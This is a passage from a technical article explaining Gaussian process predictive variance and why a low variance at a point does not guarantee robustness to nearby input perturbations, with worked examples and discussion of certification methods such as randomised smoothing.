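# Predictive variance at a point and robustness around it in Gaussian process models

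## Gaussian processes and the predictive variance at a point

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and engineers use GPs to predict unknown quantities from limited measurements, such as the ore content of rock between two boreholes, the result of a slow computer simulation at untried settings, or the torque a robot arm needs for a planned movement. Every prediction comes with a variance that measures its uncertainty at that input, which is a large part of the method's appeal. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) list gas monitoring in mines, the health of lithium-ion batteries and the detection of suspicious ships among the uses where a wrong variance could do harm.

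Anyone who acts on a prediction may also want to know how much it would change if the input changed slightly, since sensors drift, images pick up noise, and people sometimes tamper with inputs on purpose. Whether low predictive variance at a point means that the prediction will be nearly the same at nearby inputs depends on which quantity the variance describes.

### A distribution over functions

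A Gaussian process (GP) assigns a random variable f(x) to every input x so that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give this definition in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on GPs. With this definition, the user never has to handle a whole function at once. When predicting at a new input, the only inputs that matter are the training inputs and the new one, and including others does not change the prediction.

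Two ingredients fix the distribution. One is a mean function, which most users set to zero before any data arrive. The other is the covariance function or kernel, k(x, x'), which states how strongly the values at two inputs go together. A very popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which some writers call the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x') = a² exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²))

The prior variance a² is the variance of f(x) before any data. The lengthscale ℓ is roughly how far apart two inputs must be before the function values can differ much. The values at two inputs a tenth of a lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation is 0.61 at one lengthscale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three, where a measurement at one input is almost useless for predicting the value at the other. With several input dimensions, the squared distance between the two points replaces (x − x')².

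To draw a sample function from this distribution, one picks a grid of inputs, computes the kernel value for every pair, draws a random Gaussian vector with these values as its covariance matrix, and joins the points. Under the squared-exponential kernel, sample functions are infinitely differentiable and vary more slowly as ℓ increases.

### Conditioning on data

Training the model means keeping only the functions that agree with the measurements. For Gaussian variables, a closed-form formula gives the distribution of these functions. Drawing random curves and discarding those that miss the data would also work in principle, but nearly all of them would miss.

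Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with measured outputs, or labels, y₁, …, yₙ, and each label is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, **k**(x) for the column of n kernel values between x and the training inputs, **y** for the column of labels and I for the identity matrix. The distribution after conditioning, the posterior, is again a GP, with

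m(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**

v(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

c(x, x') = k(x, x') − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x')

The posterior mean m(x) is the prediction at x, and the predictive variance v(x) is the variance of f(x) about that prediction. The posterior covariance c(x, x') is the covariance between the prediction errors at x and x', so c(x, x) = v(x).

With a single observation, the matrix is just the number a² + σ², so the prediction is m(x) = k(x, x₁)y₁/(a² + σ²) and the variance is v(x) = a² − k(x, x₁)²/(a² + σ²). For example, with a = 1, ℓ = 1 and one exact measurement (σ = 0), y₁ = 1.5 at x₁ = 0, the kernel value at x = 0.5 is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. The prediction there is 0.882 × 1.5 = 1.32, and the variance is 1 − 0.882² = 0.221. The values further from x₁ are as follows.

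| x | m(x) | v(x) | √v(x) | 95% interval for f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | exactly 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.221 | 0.47 | 0.40 to 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.632 | 0.80 | −0.65 to 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.982 | 0.99 | −1.74 to 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 1.00 | −1.94 to 1.98 |

Three lengthscales away, the model is back where it started, predicting zero with the full prior variance.

In the same example, the covariance between x = 0.5 and x = 1 is 0.347, a correlation of 0.93, so if the prediction is too low at one of these inputs, it is very likely too low at the other. Between x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 the covariance is −0.172, a correlation of −0.78. Rasmussen and Williams explain that the sign changes because a smooth curve that has to pass through the data point and runs below the mean on one side of it tends to run above the mean on the other. The variances at 0.5 and −0.5, both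 0.221, do not show this relationship.

### What v(x) measures

If we draw a thousand sample functions from the posterior above, about 950 of them will have values between −0.65 and 2.47 at x = 1. The variance v(1) = 0.632 describes only the spread of these values. It does not describe the functions' slopes or show whether a function that is high at x = 1 has fallen again by x = 1.2.

The predictive variance v(x) is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the data. This reduction is never negative, so data can only lower the variance, and it is close to zero when every training input is several lengthscales from x. In effect, v(x) measures how well the training inputs cover x, with distance measured in lengthscales.

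The predictive variance v(x) gives a pointwise error bar. At each input taken alone, 95% of the sample functions lie within m(x) ± 1.96√v(x), but a function inside this band at one input can be outside it at another. Rasmussen and Williams point out that the posterior provides more than these error bars, since the same formulas give the full covariance matrix for any list of test inputs, with the predictive variances on its diagonal.

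The function's variance v(x) is easy to confuse with the variance of a new measurement at x, which is v(x) + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose the noise variance in the example is 0.1 instead of zero. After one reading at x = 0, the function's variance there is 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091, and a new reading at the same place has variance 0.191. After ten readings, these variances fall to 0.0099 and 0.110. With more readings, the function's variance approaches zero, while the variance of a new reading approaches 0.1. Rasmussen and Williams correctly include the noise when they score a model's predictions on held-out measurements, because those measurements contain noise. The noise is irrelevant to what happens when the input moves, because it adds the same constant everywhere and would be present even if the input stayed fixed.

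How much of the scatter in the data counts as noise depends partly on the model. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with ℓ = 1, a = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refitted the other two parameters with the lengthscale held at wrong values. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 because a rapidly varying curve can pass through almost every point. With ℓ = 3, it rose to 0.89 because a slowly varying curve can't follow most of the variation, so the fit treats it as noise. The same measurements can therefore produce a small or a large v(x), depending on the chosen lengthscale.

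### Labels drop out of the variance, until someone fits the kernel

The labels **y** appear in the formula for m(x) but not in the formula for v(x). So with a, ℓ and σ held fixed, the variance depends on where the measurements lie and not on their values.

Suppose a Gaussian process with a = ℓ = 1 is fitted to two noiseless measurements, at x = 0 and x = 1. If the labels are 1 and 1, the predicted curve is nearly flat between them. If they are −3 and 3, the curve climbs six units, or six prior standard deviations, within one lengthscale. The variance at x = 0.5 is 0.030 in both cases, because it does not depend on the labels. Karvonen and colleagues call this property "clearly undesirable", since two very different functions get error bars of the same size if they are measured at the same inputs.

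Geostatisticians, who call GP regression kriging, noticed this problem early. In a 1998 mailing-list message titled *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, Goovaerts complained that people often misuse the kriging variance as a measure of how reliable an estimate is. This use assumes that the size of the errors does not depend on the data values. He thought this was rarely true in practice, because the data usually vary more in some parts of a study area than in others.

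The independence lasts only as long as the kernel parameters stay fixed, though, and in practice most users estimate them from the data. The standard method picks the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the labels actually observed. Its logarithm is

log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y** − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

and the first term contains the labels. Through the fitted parameters they find their way back into v(x).

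Karvonen and colleagues give a closed-form solution for fitting the prior variance alone to noise-free data. The fitted a² equals **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y**/n, with K computed at a = 1. Multiplying all labels by a number therefore scales the error bars by the same factor. In the two-measurement example, the fitted a² is 0.62 for the flat labels and 22.9 for the steep ones. The variance at x = 0.5, which was the same for both sets of labels before fitting, becomes 0.019 for the flat labels and 0.70 for the steep ones, a ratio of about 37.

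Rescaling is a crude repair because the fitted a² multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor. If the true function is smooth on the left and jagged on the right, two inputs equally well covered by data, one on each side, still get equal variances, too large on the left and too small on the right. Rescaling therefore does not resolve Goovaerts's complaint.

Fitting the kernel's scale parameter limits how overconfident a Gaussian process model can become as data accumulate. Karvonen and colleagues call a model overconfident at an input if its predictive standard deviation there shrinks faster than the true error as the number of measurements N grows. They studied kernels with finitely smooth sample functions, such as the Matérn family, and noise-free data that cover the region evenly. In this setting, if the scale is fitted, the standard deviation shrinks at most a factor of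 order √N faster than the true error, even when the smoothness assumed by the kernel is far from that of the function. If the scale is held fixed, the gap can grow considerably faster. Their proof covers only the scale parameter, whereas most applications also fit the lengthscale.

The lengthscale has the larger effect on the shape of v(x). In the single-observation example, the same measurement gives a variance at x = 0.5 of 0.94 with ℓ = 0.3, 0.22 with ℓ = 1 and 0.027 with ℓ = 3. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, write that a lengthscale that is too short produces under-confident variances and one that is too long produces over-confident ones.

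For some functions, the fitted lengthscale provably never settles on a value, however much data is collected. The proof covers the one-dimensional, noise-free case with a fixed true function and the squared-exponential kernel. If the function is band-limited, meaning it contains no frequencies above some cutoff, the fitted lengthscale grows without limit, at least in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of measurements. Cross-validation, which chooses parameters by predicting each label from the others, has the same problem. The guaranteed growth is slow (going from 100 to 10,000 measurements raises the lower bound by a factor of 1.4), so it may not matter much at ordinary sample sizes. Still, such a function has no "true" lengthscale that would make the predictive variance correct.

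### How variance enters a classifier

In classification with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the GP describes a latent function f, which gives each point a hidden score that can be any real number. A squashing function then turns the score into a probability. The probit model uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the probability of class +1 at x is Φ(f(x)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.977.

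Since f(x) is uncertain, the model has to average Φ(f(x)) over its posterior. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, state the result for a Gaussian posterior:

class probability = Φ( m(x) / √(1 + v(x)) )

Drawing a positive label with probability Φ(f) is equivalent to adding standard normal noise to f and checking whether the sum is positive. If f is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the sum is Gaussian with mean m and variance 1 + v, so the probability of a positive label is Φ(m/√(1 + v)).

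With a latent mean of 2, the class probability is 0.977 when v = 0, Φ(1) = 0.841 when v = 3, and Φ(0.5) = 0.691 when v = 15. Increasing the variance moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so if the decision is simply the more probable class, it depends only on the sign of m(x). A mean of 0.5 with no variance gives the same 0.691 as a mean of 2 with variance 15, so a moderate class probability may come from an input near the border between the classes or from one far from any data.

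In a classifier, even m(x) and v(x) are approximations. They are exact in regression because a Gaussian prior combined with Gaussian noise gives a Gaussian posterior. In classification, a label of +1 multiplies the prior by Φ(f), which smoothly reduces the weight on negative scores and leaves a skewed distribution with no convenient formula. The usual remedy is to approximate this distribution with a Gaussian. Laplace's method finds the peak of the posterior and computes the variance from the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each label's factor with a Gaussian-shaped one, chosen to match the total mass, mean and variance that the real factor would have produced, and cycles through the labels until the values stop changing.

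Laplace's method and EP can disagree a good deal. Kuss and Rasmussen illustrate why with a single latent value, a prior variance of 25 and one label of +1. The true posterior has mean 3.91 and variance 9.70, and EP reproduces both. The posterior is skewed, with its peak much closer to zero than its mean, so Laplace's method gives a mean of 1.85 and a variance of 5.47. The correct probability that a second label at the same input is also +1 is 0.911, while EP gives 0.884 and Laplace gives 0.767. Laplace's prediction is less confident despite its smaller variance, because it underestimates the mean by proportionally more than the variance. Comparing only the variances would wrongly suggest that Laplace's prediction is the more confident one.

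On real data the gap can be larger. Kuss and Rasmussen trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using 767 images. For one of these images, EP gave one class a probability below 0.1%, while Laplace gave it about 18%. A long random simulation of the exact posterior agreed with EP. Such differences barely affect the error rate, which depends only on the sign of the mean. On a data set about the sex of crabs, both methods misclassified 2.0% of cases, but by Kuss and Rasmussen's measure the EP probabilities carried 0.908 bits of information per test label and the Laplace probabilities 0.682. In *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) later compared a wider range of methods and recommended EP in almost every case, unless computing time is very short.

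In classification, unlike regression, the predictive variance also depends on the labels, even with fixed kernel parameters. The formula has the same form, but a diagonal matrix W⁻¹ replaces the noise term σ²I. The entries of W express how sharply each label constrains the latent function, and they depend on the fit and therefore on the labels. Nickisch and Rasmussen show one consequence in a one-dimensional illustration, where uncertainty about the latent function is smallest at the decision boundary, the point where the smallest push would change the class. A label gives only the sign of the latent function, so deep inside a class its value could be 3 or 30 and fit the labels about equally well. Between a +1 and a nearby −1, the function has to pass through zero, which constrains its value much more tightly.

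### Small changes to the input

A large literature studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model err. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) argue that test accuracy does not capture how a model behaves under such attacks. They study GP models over a neighbourhood T, a closed and bounded set of inputs that contains the test point x\*. For an image, T might contain every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by no more than some small amount. The worst input in T matters most because an attacker will look for it.

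A property that probably holds at each input of T may still fail somewhere in T. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) give a simple example with ten inputs whose random values are independent. Each value stays below a safety threshold with probability 0.85, so all ten stay below it with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. Nearby values of a GP are far from independent, so the probability for a small neighbourhood could be much higher, depending on the covariance between the points, but T usually contains infinitely many inputs instead of ten.

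A small predictive variance v(x\*) does not by itself show that the output is stable near x\*. The variance describes the spread of possible function values at one input, and in regression with a fixed kernel it would be the same whether the nearby labels were roughly constant or changed steeply. There is still some reason to associate a small variance with stability. It usually means that training inputs lie close by, and under a smooth kernel with a long lengthscale, sample functions do not change much over a short distance.

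## What a robustness guarantee over a neighbourhood says

The word "robust" covers several claims about a model, and a model can satisfy one while failing another on the same neighbourhood T. Many of these claims come with a probability, which may be over sample functions, perturbations of one input, or future inputs. A guarantee of "95% robustness" means little unless the author specifies which of these is random.

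### The probability that the function changes

Cardelli and colleagues define two failure probabilities for a trained GP. For a test point x\*, a neighbourhood T and a tolerance δ > 0, they are

φ₁ = P( f(x\*) − f(x) > δ for some x in T )

φ₂ = P( |f(x\*) − f(x)| > δ for some x in T )

φ₁ is the posterior probability that a sample function falls more than δ below its value at x\* somewhere in T, and φ₂ is the posterior probability that it moves more than δ from that value in either direction somewhere in T. A model has probabilistic safety at level 1 − ε if φ₁ ≤ ε, and probabilistic invariance at that level if φ₂ ≤ ε. For a model with several outputs, φ₁ is defined for one output at a time, while φ₂ uses a distance between the output vectors.

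The one-sided version suits classification scores. A fall in the score of the correct class is dangerous, while a rise only makes the classification more confident. Every function that falls too far has also changed too far, so φ₁ can't exceed φ₂. (The proof sketch in the paper has the difference the other way round, which would count rises instead of falls. Anyone using the one-sided formulas should check the direction.)

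φ₁ and φ₂ are easy to compute for a GP whose sample functions are all straight lines with slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let T contain every input within 0.5 of x\*, and let δ = 0.3. A line falls more than 0.3 below its value at x\* somewhere in T if its slope is above 0.6 or below −0.6, because rising lines are lower to the left of x\* and falling lines are lower to the right. So φ₁ and φ₂ are both 0.549. If T contains only the inputs to the right of x\*, φ₁ decreases to 0.274 because rising lines no longer count towards it, while φ₂ remains 0.549.

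These definitions compare each function with its own value at x\*, so a flat function counts as safe even if its height is very uncertain. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead use a fixed set S of acceptable outputs. For neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights, they consider the probability that a network drawn from the posterior sends every input in T into S. The two choices can give very different answers. If all sample functions are flat, with a standard normal height, and S runs from −0.3 to 0.3, only 23.6% of them stay in S, although φ₂ is zero. A fixed set makes sense for a requirement such as a pressure limit, while comparison with f(x\*) makes more sense when the concern is that a small input error might have changed the answer.

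### Failing at one input and failing somewhere

At a single input x, the difference f(x\*) − f(x) is Gaussian, so the probability that it exceeds δ is easy to compute. It is tempting to compute this for every x in T and report the largest value. That value is only a lower limit on φ₁:

max over x in T of P( f(x\*) − f(x) > δ ) ≤ P( f(x\*) − f(x) > δ for some x in T )

The inequality holds because a function that fails at a particular input also fails somewhere. The right-hand side is larger when different functions fail at different inputs. In the straight-line example with T on both sides of x\*, no single input has a failure probability above 0.274, but 54.9% of the lines fail somewhere, because no line fails on both sides.

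The ten-point example of Cardelli and colleagues has the same gap, but with a fixed threshold. The value at each input is safe with probability 0.85, but if the values are independent, the probability that all ten are safe is only 0.197. If the ten values are instead always equal, they are all safe or all unsafe together, and the probability that all ten are safe is 0.85.

Without any assumption about the dependence, a pointwise probability of 0.85 is compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.85. The joint probability can be zero because the probabilities of the ten failure events, 0.15 each, add up to 1.5, which is enough to arrange the events so that at least one always happens.

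Slepian's inequality narrows this range for Gaussian variables. It compares two sets of jointly Gaussian variables with the same means and variances. If every pair in the first set has a covariance at least as large as the matching pair in the second, then the variables in the first set are at least as likely to all stay below any given thresholds. Ten values with non-negative correlations are therefore at least as likely to all be safe as ten independent ones, so the joint probability is at least 0.197. It can't exceed 0.85, because all ten can't be safe more often than one of them is. If every pair has the same correlation, the probabilities are as follows.

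| Correlation between each pair | Probability that all ten are safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.85 |

Independence is unrealistic for nearby inputs. Under a squared-exponential kernel, function values a tenth of a lengthscale apart have a prior correlation of 0.995, so ten closely packed inputs belong near the bottom of the table, where the joint probability almost equals the pointwise probability. I think most statisticians would agree for a fixed threshold and a neighbourhood much smaller than the lengthscale.

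But a robustness guarantee rarely meets those conditions. Conditioning on data can make correlations negative. In the single-observation example, the prediction errors at 0.5 and −0.5 had a correlation of −0.78, so Slepian's lower limit does not apply to them. Two values with that correlation, each safe with probability 0.85, are both safe with probability 0.70, slightly less than the 0.72 for independent values.

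Also, φ₁ and φ₂ depend on differences from f(x\*), and smoothness makes these differences negatively correlated on opposite sides of x\*. A smooth function that rises to the right of x\* usually falls to the left. With more input dimensions there are more directions in which to fall, and the gap can become enormous. Suppose there are ten input dimensions and every sample function is a tilted plane, with an independent standard normal slope in each dimension. Let T be a ball of radius r around x\*, and let δ = 2r. At any single input in T, the probability of a drop larger than δ is at most 0.023. But each plane has its own steepest direction, and 94.7% of the planes drop by more than δ somewhere in the ball. Nearby function values are very strongly correlated here, and the pointwise figure is still wrong by a factor of about 40. (A real posterior will usually be less uncertain about some slopes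 than others, which reduces the gap.)

Checking many inputs at once helps, but a function can still fail between the points checked. For a GP with two inputs, Cardelli and colleagues drew 10,000 sample functions and evaluated each at 2,025 points around the test point. They describe the result as an under-approximation for this reason, and note that a sufficiently fine grid is infeasible for images. They instead prove an upper bound on φ₁ and φ₂.

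### Stability of the decision

Most users never see a sample function. They see one class label or one predicted number, and Patanè and colleagues define robustness for that output. Write ŷ(x) for the model's decision at x. The model is robust at x\* if ŷ(x) stays within δ of ŷ(x\*) for every x in T. In classification they set δ to zero, so the predicted class must be the same throughout T. In regression with squared-error loss, the decision is the posterior mean, so the condition becomes

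|m(x\*) − m(x)| ≤ δ for every x in T

For a given model, a robustness guarantee over a neighbourhood is either true or false, not probabilistic. The straight-line example has a mean slope of zero, so its posterior mean is flat and its decision is robust for any δ, however small. Yet 54.9% of its sample functions change by more than 0.3.

In regression, a φ₂ of at most one half implies a robust decision, though a robust decision implies nothing about φ₂. If the posterior mean changed by more than δ between x\* and some x in the neighbourhood, the Gaussian difference between f(x\*) and f(x) would have a mean larger than δ in magnitude. More than half of the sample functions would then fail at that x alone, so φ₂ would exceed one half.

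Patanè and colleagues point out that their regression condition ignores the predictive variance, whereas class probabilities depend on it. But with two classes and a probit model, the more probable class depends only on the sign of the latent mean m(x). The variance matters when the user requires a class probability higher than 0.5. Suppose a system acts only if the class probability is at least 0.9, the latent mean is 2 everywhere in T, and the variance rises from 0 at x\* to 3 at the edge. The probability then falls from 0.977 to 0.841, so the system acts at x\* but not at the edge.

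Wicker and colleagues apply the same idea to a network that distinguishes speed-limit signs from warning signs. They considered every image whose colour values each differ by at most 2 steps out of 255 from those in a photograph of a 50 km/h sign. They proved that the probability of "speed limit" is at least 0.81 for all of these images, so the decision is the same across the set. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class's probability reaches 0.75 anywhere in the corresponding set, so the network stays uncertain throughout it.

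A robust decision can still be wrong, because a model that misclassifies x\* and every point around it in the same way satisfies the definition.

### Random changes to the input

Some researchers keep the classifier fixed and make the perturbation random, to model cases such as a camera going out of focus, where no attacker is searching for the worst image. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define robustness as the probability that the classifier gives the true label when a random perturbation of limited size is applied to the input. They call this "probabilistic robustness", but Wicker and colleagues use the same term for a probability over networks drawn from a posterior.

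Two standard image networks were tested on pictures of bowel tissue. The smaller one, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but its robustness score was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored hardly any better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

Random perturbations are a milder test than a search over T. In the straight-line example, a line drawn at random has dropped by more than 0.3 at an input drawn uniformly from T with probability 0.117, compared with 0.274 at the worst single input and 0.549 somewhere in T. The three probabilities always come in this order, because an average can't exceed the largest value. As Cardelli and colleagues note, their definition therefore remains a sound notion of safety when the perturbations follow a distribution, even an unknown one, as long as it stays within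 T.

In high dimensions, the difference between random noise and a deliberate attack is much greater. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a classifier has a flat decision boundary at Euclidean distance 1 from the image, an attacker can reach it with a change of length 1. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 on every number has a typical length of about 194, yet it crosses the boundary only 2.3% of the time, because almost all of it is parallel to the boundary. A classifier can therefore usually withstand heavy random noise and still have an adversarial example close by.

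Training methods can favour either worst-case behaviour or average behaviour under noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples, so that training for the worst case does not worsen the network's average behaviour.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also produce a guarantee against every small perturbation, provided the user is willing to replace the classifier. In randomised smoothing, one takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, and outputs the class that the classifier chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far the new, smoothed classifier is robust. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the original classifier chooses the top class under noise at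 x. With two classes, the smoothed classifier gives the same class at every input closer to x than

R = τ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. With more classes, it is (τ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the most fragile classifier compatible with p. Moving the input by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise. They show that the top class loses the most probability if the original classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The top class's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/τ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

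The result is a form of decision robustness in which T is the ball of radius R. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original classifier may still have adversarial examples inside the ball. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images. At a radius of 3, this fell to 12%.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that an unlucky sample makes the certified radius too large. More sampling can make this chance as small as the user likes. But the failure probability φ₁ describes the model's remaining uncertainty about the function, so only more data or a different model will change it.

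In regression, smoothing even provides a variance that does certify robustness. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace a function with its average under Gaussian input noise. If C is the variance of the original function's output under that noise, the smoothed prediction changes by less than δ within a radius of

R = τ √( ln(1 + δ²/C) )

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the radius is 0.63 for C = 0.25 and 0.24 for C = 4. Low variance means high robustness here because C measures how much one fixed function varies as its input moves. The predictive variance v(x) measures how much many functions differ at a fixed input, so substituting it for C would give a meaningless radius.

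The formula is conservative because C does not distinguish a steady slope from erratic variation. A straight line with slope 1 has C = 0.25 at this noise level, and the formula certifies a radius of 0.63, although the line changes by 1 only over a distance of 1. Zhang and Frank also derive a bound that uses the slope of the smoothed function, which gives a radius of exactly 1 for the straight line.

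### Guarantees over future inputs

Certifying one image by smoothing can take thousands of runs of the network. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a test that takes less computation but sometimes wrongly approves an input. They tune it on a sample of typical inputs so that, on average over future inputs, the probability of approving an input whose prediction a perturbation has flipped is at most 5%. This probability is over the clean inputs that arrive, since the attacker may choose the worst perturbation within the allowed radius.

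On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.06% of images, using 1,950 noisy copies of each image for the certificate. The one-copy test certified 56.11%, with an error rate of 2.29%. This may be a good trade-off for a system that handles millions of images, but it is a poor one for somebody who needs to know about a particular image, because the 5% error limit holds only on average and the errors may all fall on one kind of input.

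## How far each measure fixes the other

The failure probabilities φ₁ and φ₂ concern the difference between f(x) and f(x\*), while the predictive variance v(x\*) concerns f(x\*) alone. How much we can infer about either measure from the other depends on the distribution of that difference.

### The variance of a difference

The difference f(x) − f(x\*) is Gaussian with mean m(x) − m(x\*). The variance of any difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. This gives the increment variance

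s²(x) = v(x) + v(x\*) − 2c(x, x\*)

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* uses the same mean and variance to establish when sample functions are continuous, because continuity at x\* means that this difference shrinks to zero as x approaches x\*. Writing s(x) for the standard deviation, the probability that the function rises by more than δ between x\* and one other input x is

P( f(x) − f(x\*) > δ ) = Φ( (m(x) − m(x\*) − δ) / s(x) )

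For a fall of more than δ, the two means change places.

Robustness at x therefore depends on the change in the mean and on s(x), and v(x\*) determines neither. The variance v(x\*) is one of three terms in s²(x), and the covariance term can cancel it almost completely. For example, if f(x) and f(x\*) both have variance 1, s²(x) is 0.02 when their correlation is 0.99, 2 when they are independent, and 4 when their correlation is −1.

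The error bars alone do not give the covariance between errors at different inputs. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) points out that a joint calculation is needed to find how these errors are related.

Good error bars don't guarantee good covariances either, so a model could have a correct v(x) everywhere and still have the wrong s²(x). Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, note that most work on uncertainty in deep learning covers only means and variances at single inputs. They compared how accurately Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks predict correlations between inputs, and found considerable differences. The natural score, the joint likelihood of several test labels, depended too heavily on the individual error bars. They had to adjust each model's means and variances to match a reference model before the score reflected the correlations.

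### An exact measurement at an unstable point

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel of prior variance 1 and lengthscale 0.1, and one noise-free measurement of 0 at x\* = 0, has v(x\*) = 0, the smallest possible variance. Because no uncertainty about f(0) remains, the covariance c(x, 0) is also zero, so s²(x) = v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/0.01). The posterior mean is zero everywhere.

| x | v(x) = s²(x) | s(x) | Probability that f moves by more than 0.5 |
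|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.10 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.03 | 0.086 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.221 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

More than half of the sample functions have moved by over 0.5 at x = 0.1. For a neighbourhood T from −0.1 to 0.1, φ₂ is at least 77%, because that share of the functions have moved by over 0.5 at −0.1 or 0.1.

A perfect measurement at x\* reduces v(x\*) from the largest value this kernel allows to the smallest, but it lowers the failure probability at x = 0.1 only from 0.57 to 0.53.

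A perturbation of 0.1 is arguably not small here, because it is a full lengthscale. The first row of the table supports this, as the function is very stable over a tenth of a lengthscale. But v(x\*) doesn't show whether a perturbation is small relative to the lengthscale, because at a point with a noise-free measurement it is zero for every lengthscale.

### A stable function of unknown height

Now let the lengthscale be 10, and let x\* lie 40 units from the nearest measurement, with T extending 0.1 to either side of x\*. The data have practically no effect at this distance, so v(x\*) = 1, the maximum. The 95% interval for f(x\*) runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

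The correlation between f(x\*) and the value of f at the edge of T is 0.99995, so the increment variance there is 2 − 2 × 0.99995 = 0.0001, and s is 0.01. A change of 0.05 would be five standard deviations, and fewer than one sample function in a million changes by that much between x\* and the edge. Each sample function is almost level across T, but its height could be almost anything the prior allows.

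This stability comes entirely from the kernel, with no measurement near x\* to support it. If the true function varies faster there than the lengthscale implies, the calculated failure probability will be much too low. With a lengthscale of 1 instead of 10, s at the edge of T would be 0.1, ten times as large, while v(x\*) would still be 1. The predictive variance doesn't depend on the lengthscale far from the data or at a noise-free measurement.

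### The same variances with different labels

The posterior mean was flat in both examples so far. To see its effect, we can take noise-free measurements at 0 and 1, a lengthscale of 0.5 and prior variance 1, and compare the labels (0, 0) with (0, 5). With a fixed kernel, both sets of labels give the same v(x), c(x, x') and s²(x) at every input.

For x\* = 0 and x = 0.2, s² is 0.124 and s is 0.352. With labels (0, 0), the mean at 0.2 is 0, so the probability of a rise above 0.5 is Φ(−0.5/0.352) = 0.08. With labels (0, 5), the mean at 0.2 is 0.780, and the probability is Φ(0.280/0.352) = 0.79. The two models have the same variances and covariances, but the second is about ten times as likely to fail this test.

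A label of 5 is rather extreme, since it lies five prior standard deviations from zero. With the much less surprising labels (0, 2), the probability of a rise above 0.5 is 0.30, still nearly four times the figure for (0, 0). Refitting the prior variance to the labels (0, 5) gives 12.7 instead of 1, which raises v(0.2) from 0.124 to 1.58 and lowers the probability to 0.59. But a single prior variance for the whole model would hardly change in response to a steep stretch in a small part of a large data set.

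### The slope at x\*

If f is differentiable, the change f(x\* + h) − f(x\*) for a small displacement h is close to the dot product of h and the gradient ∇f(x\*), the vector of partial derivatives at x\*. Robustness in a very small neighbourhood therefore depends on the posterior distribution of this gradient.

Differentiation is a linear operation, so the gradient of a GP is Gaussian as well. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives its posterior at a single point as a Gaussian vector with one entry per input dimension. Its mean is the gradient of m at x\*. The entries of its covariance matrix G are the second derivatives of the posterior covariance, ∂²c(x, x')/∂xᵢ∂x'ⱼ, taken at x = x' = x\*. For small h,

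s²(x\* + h) ≈ hᵀ G h

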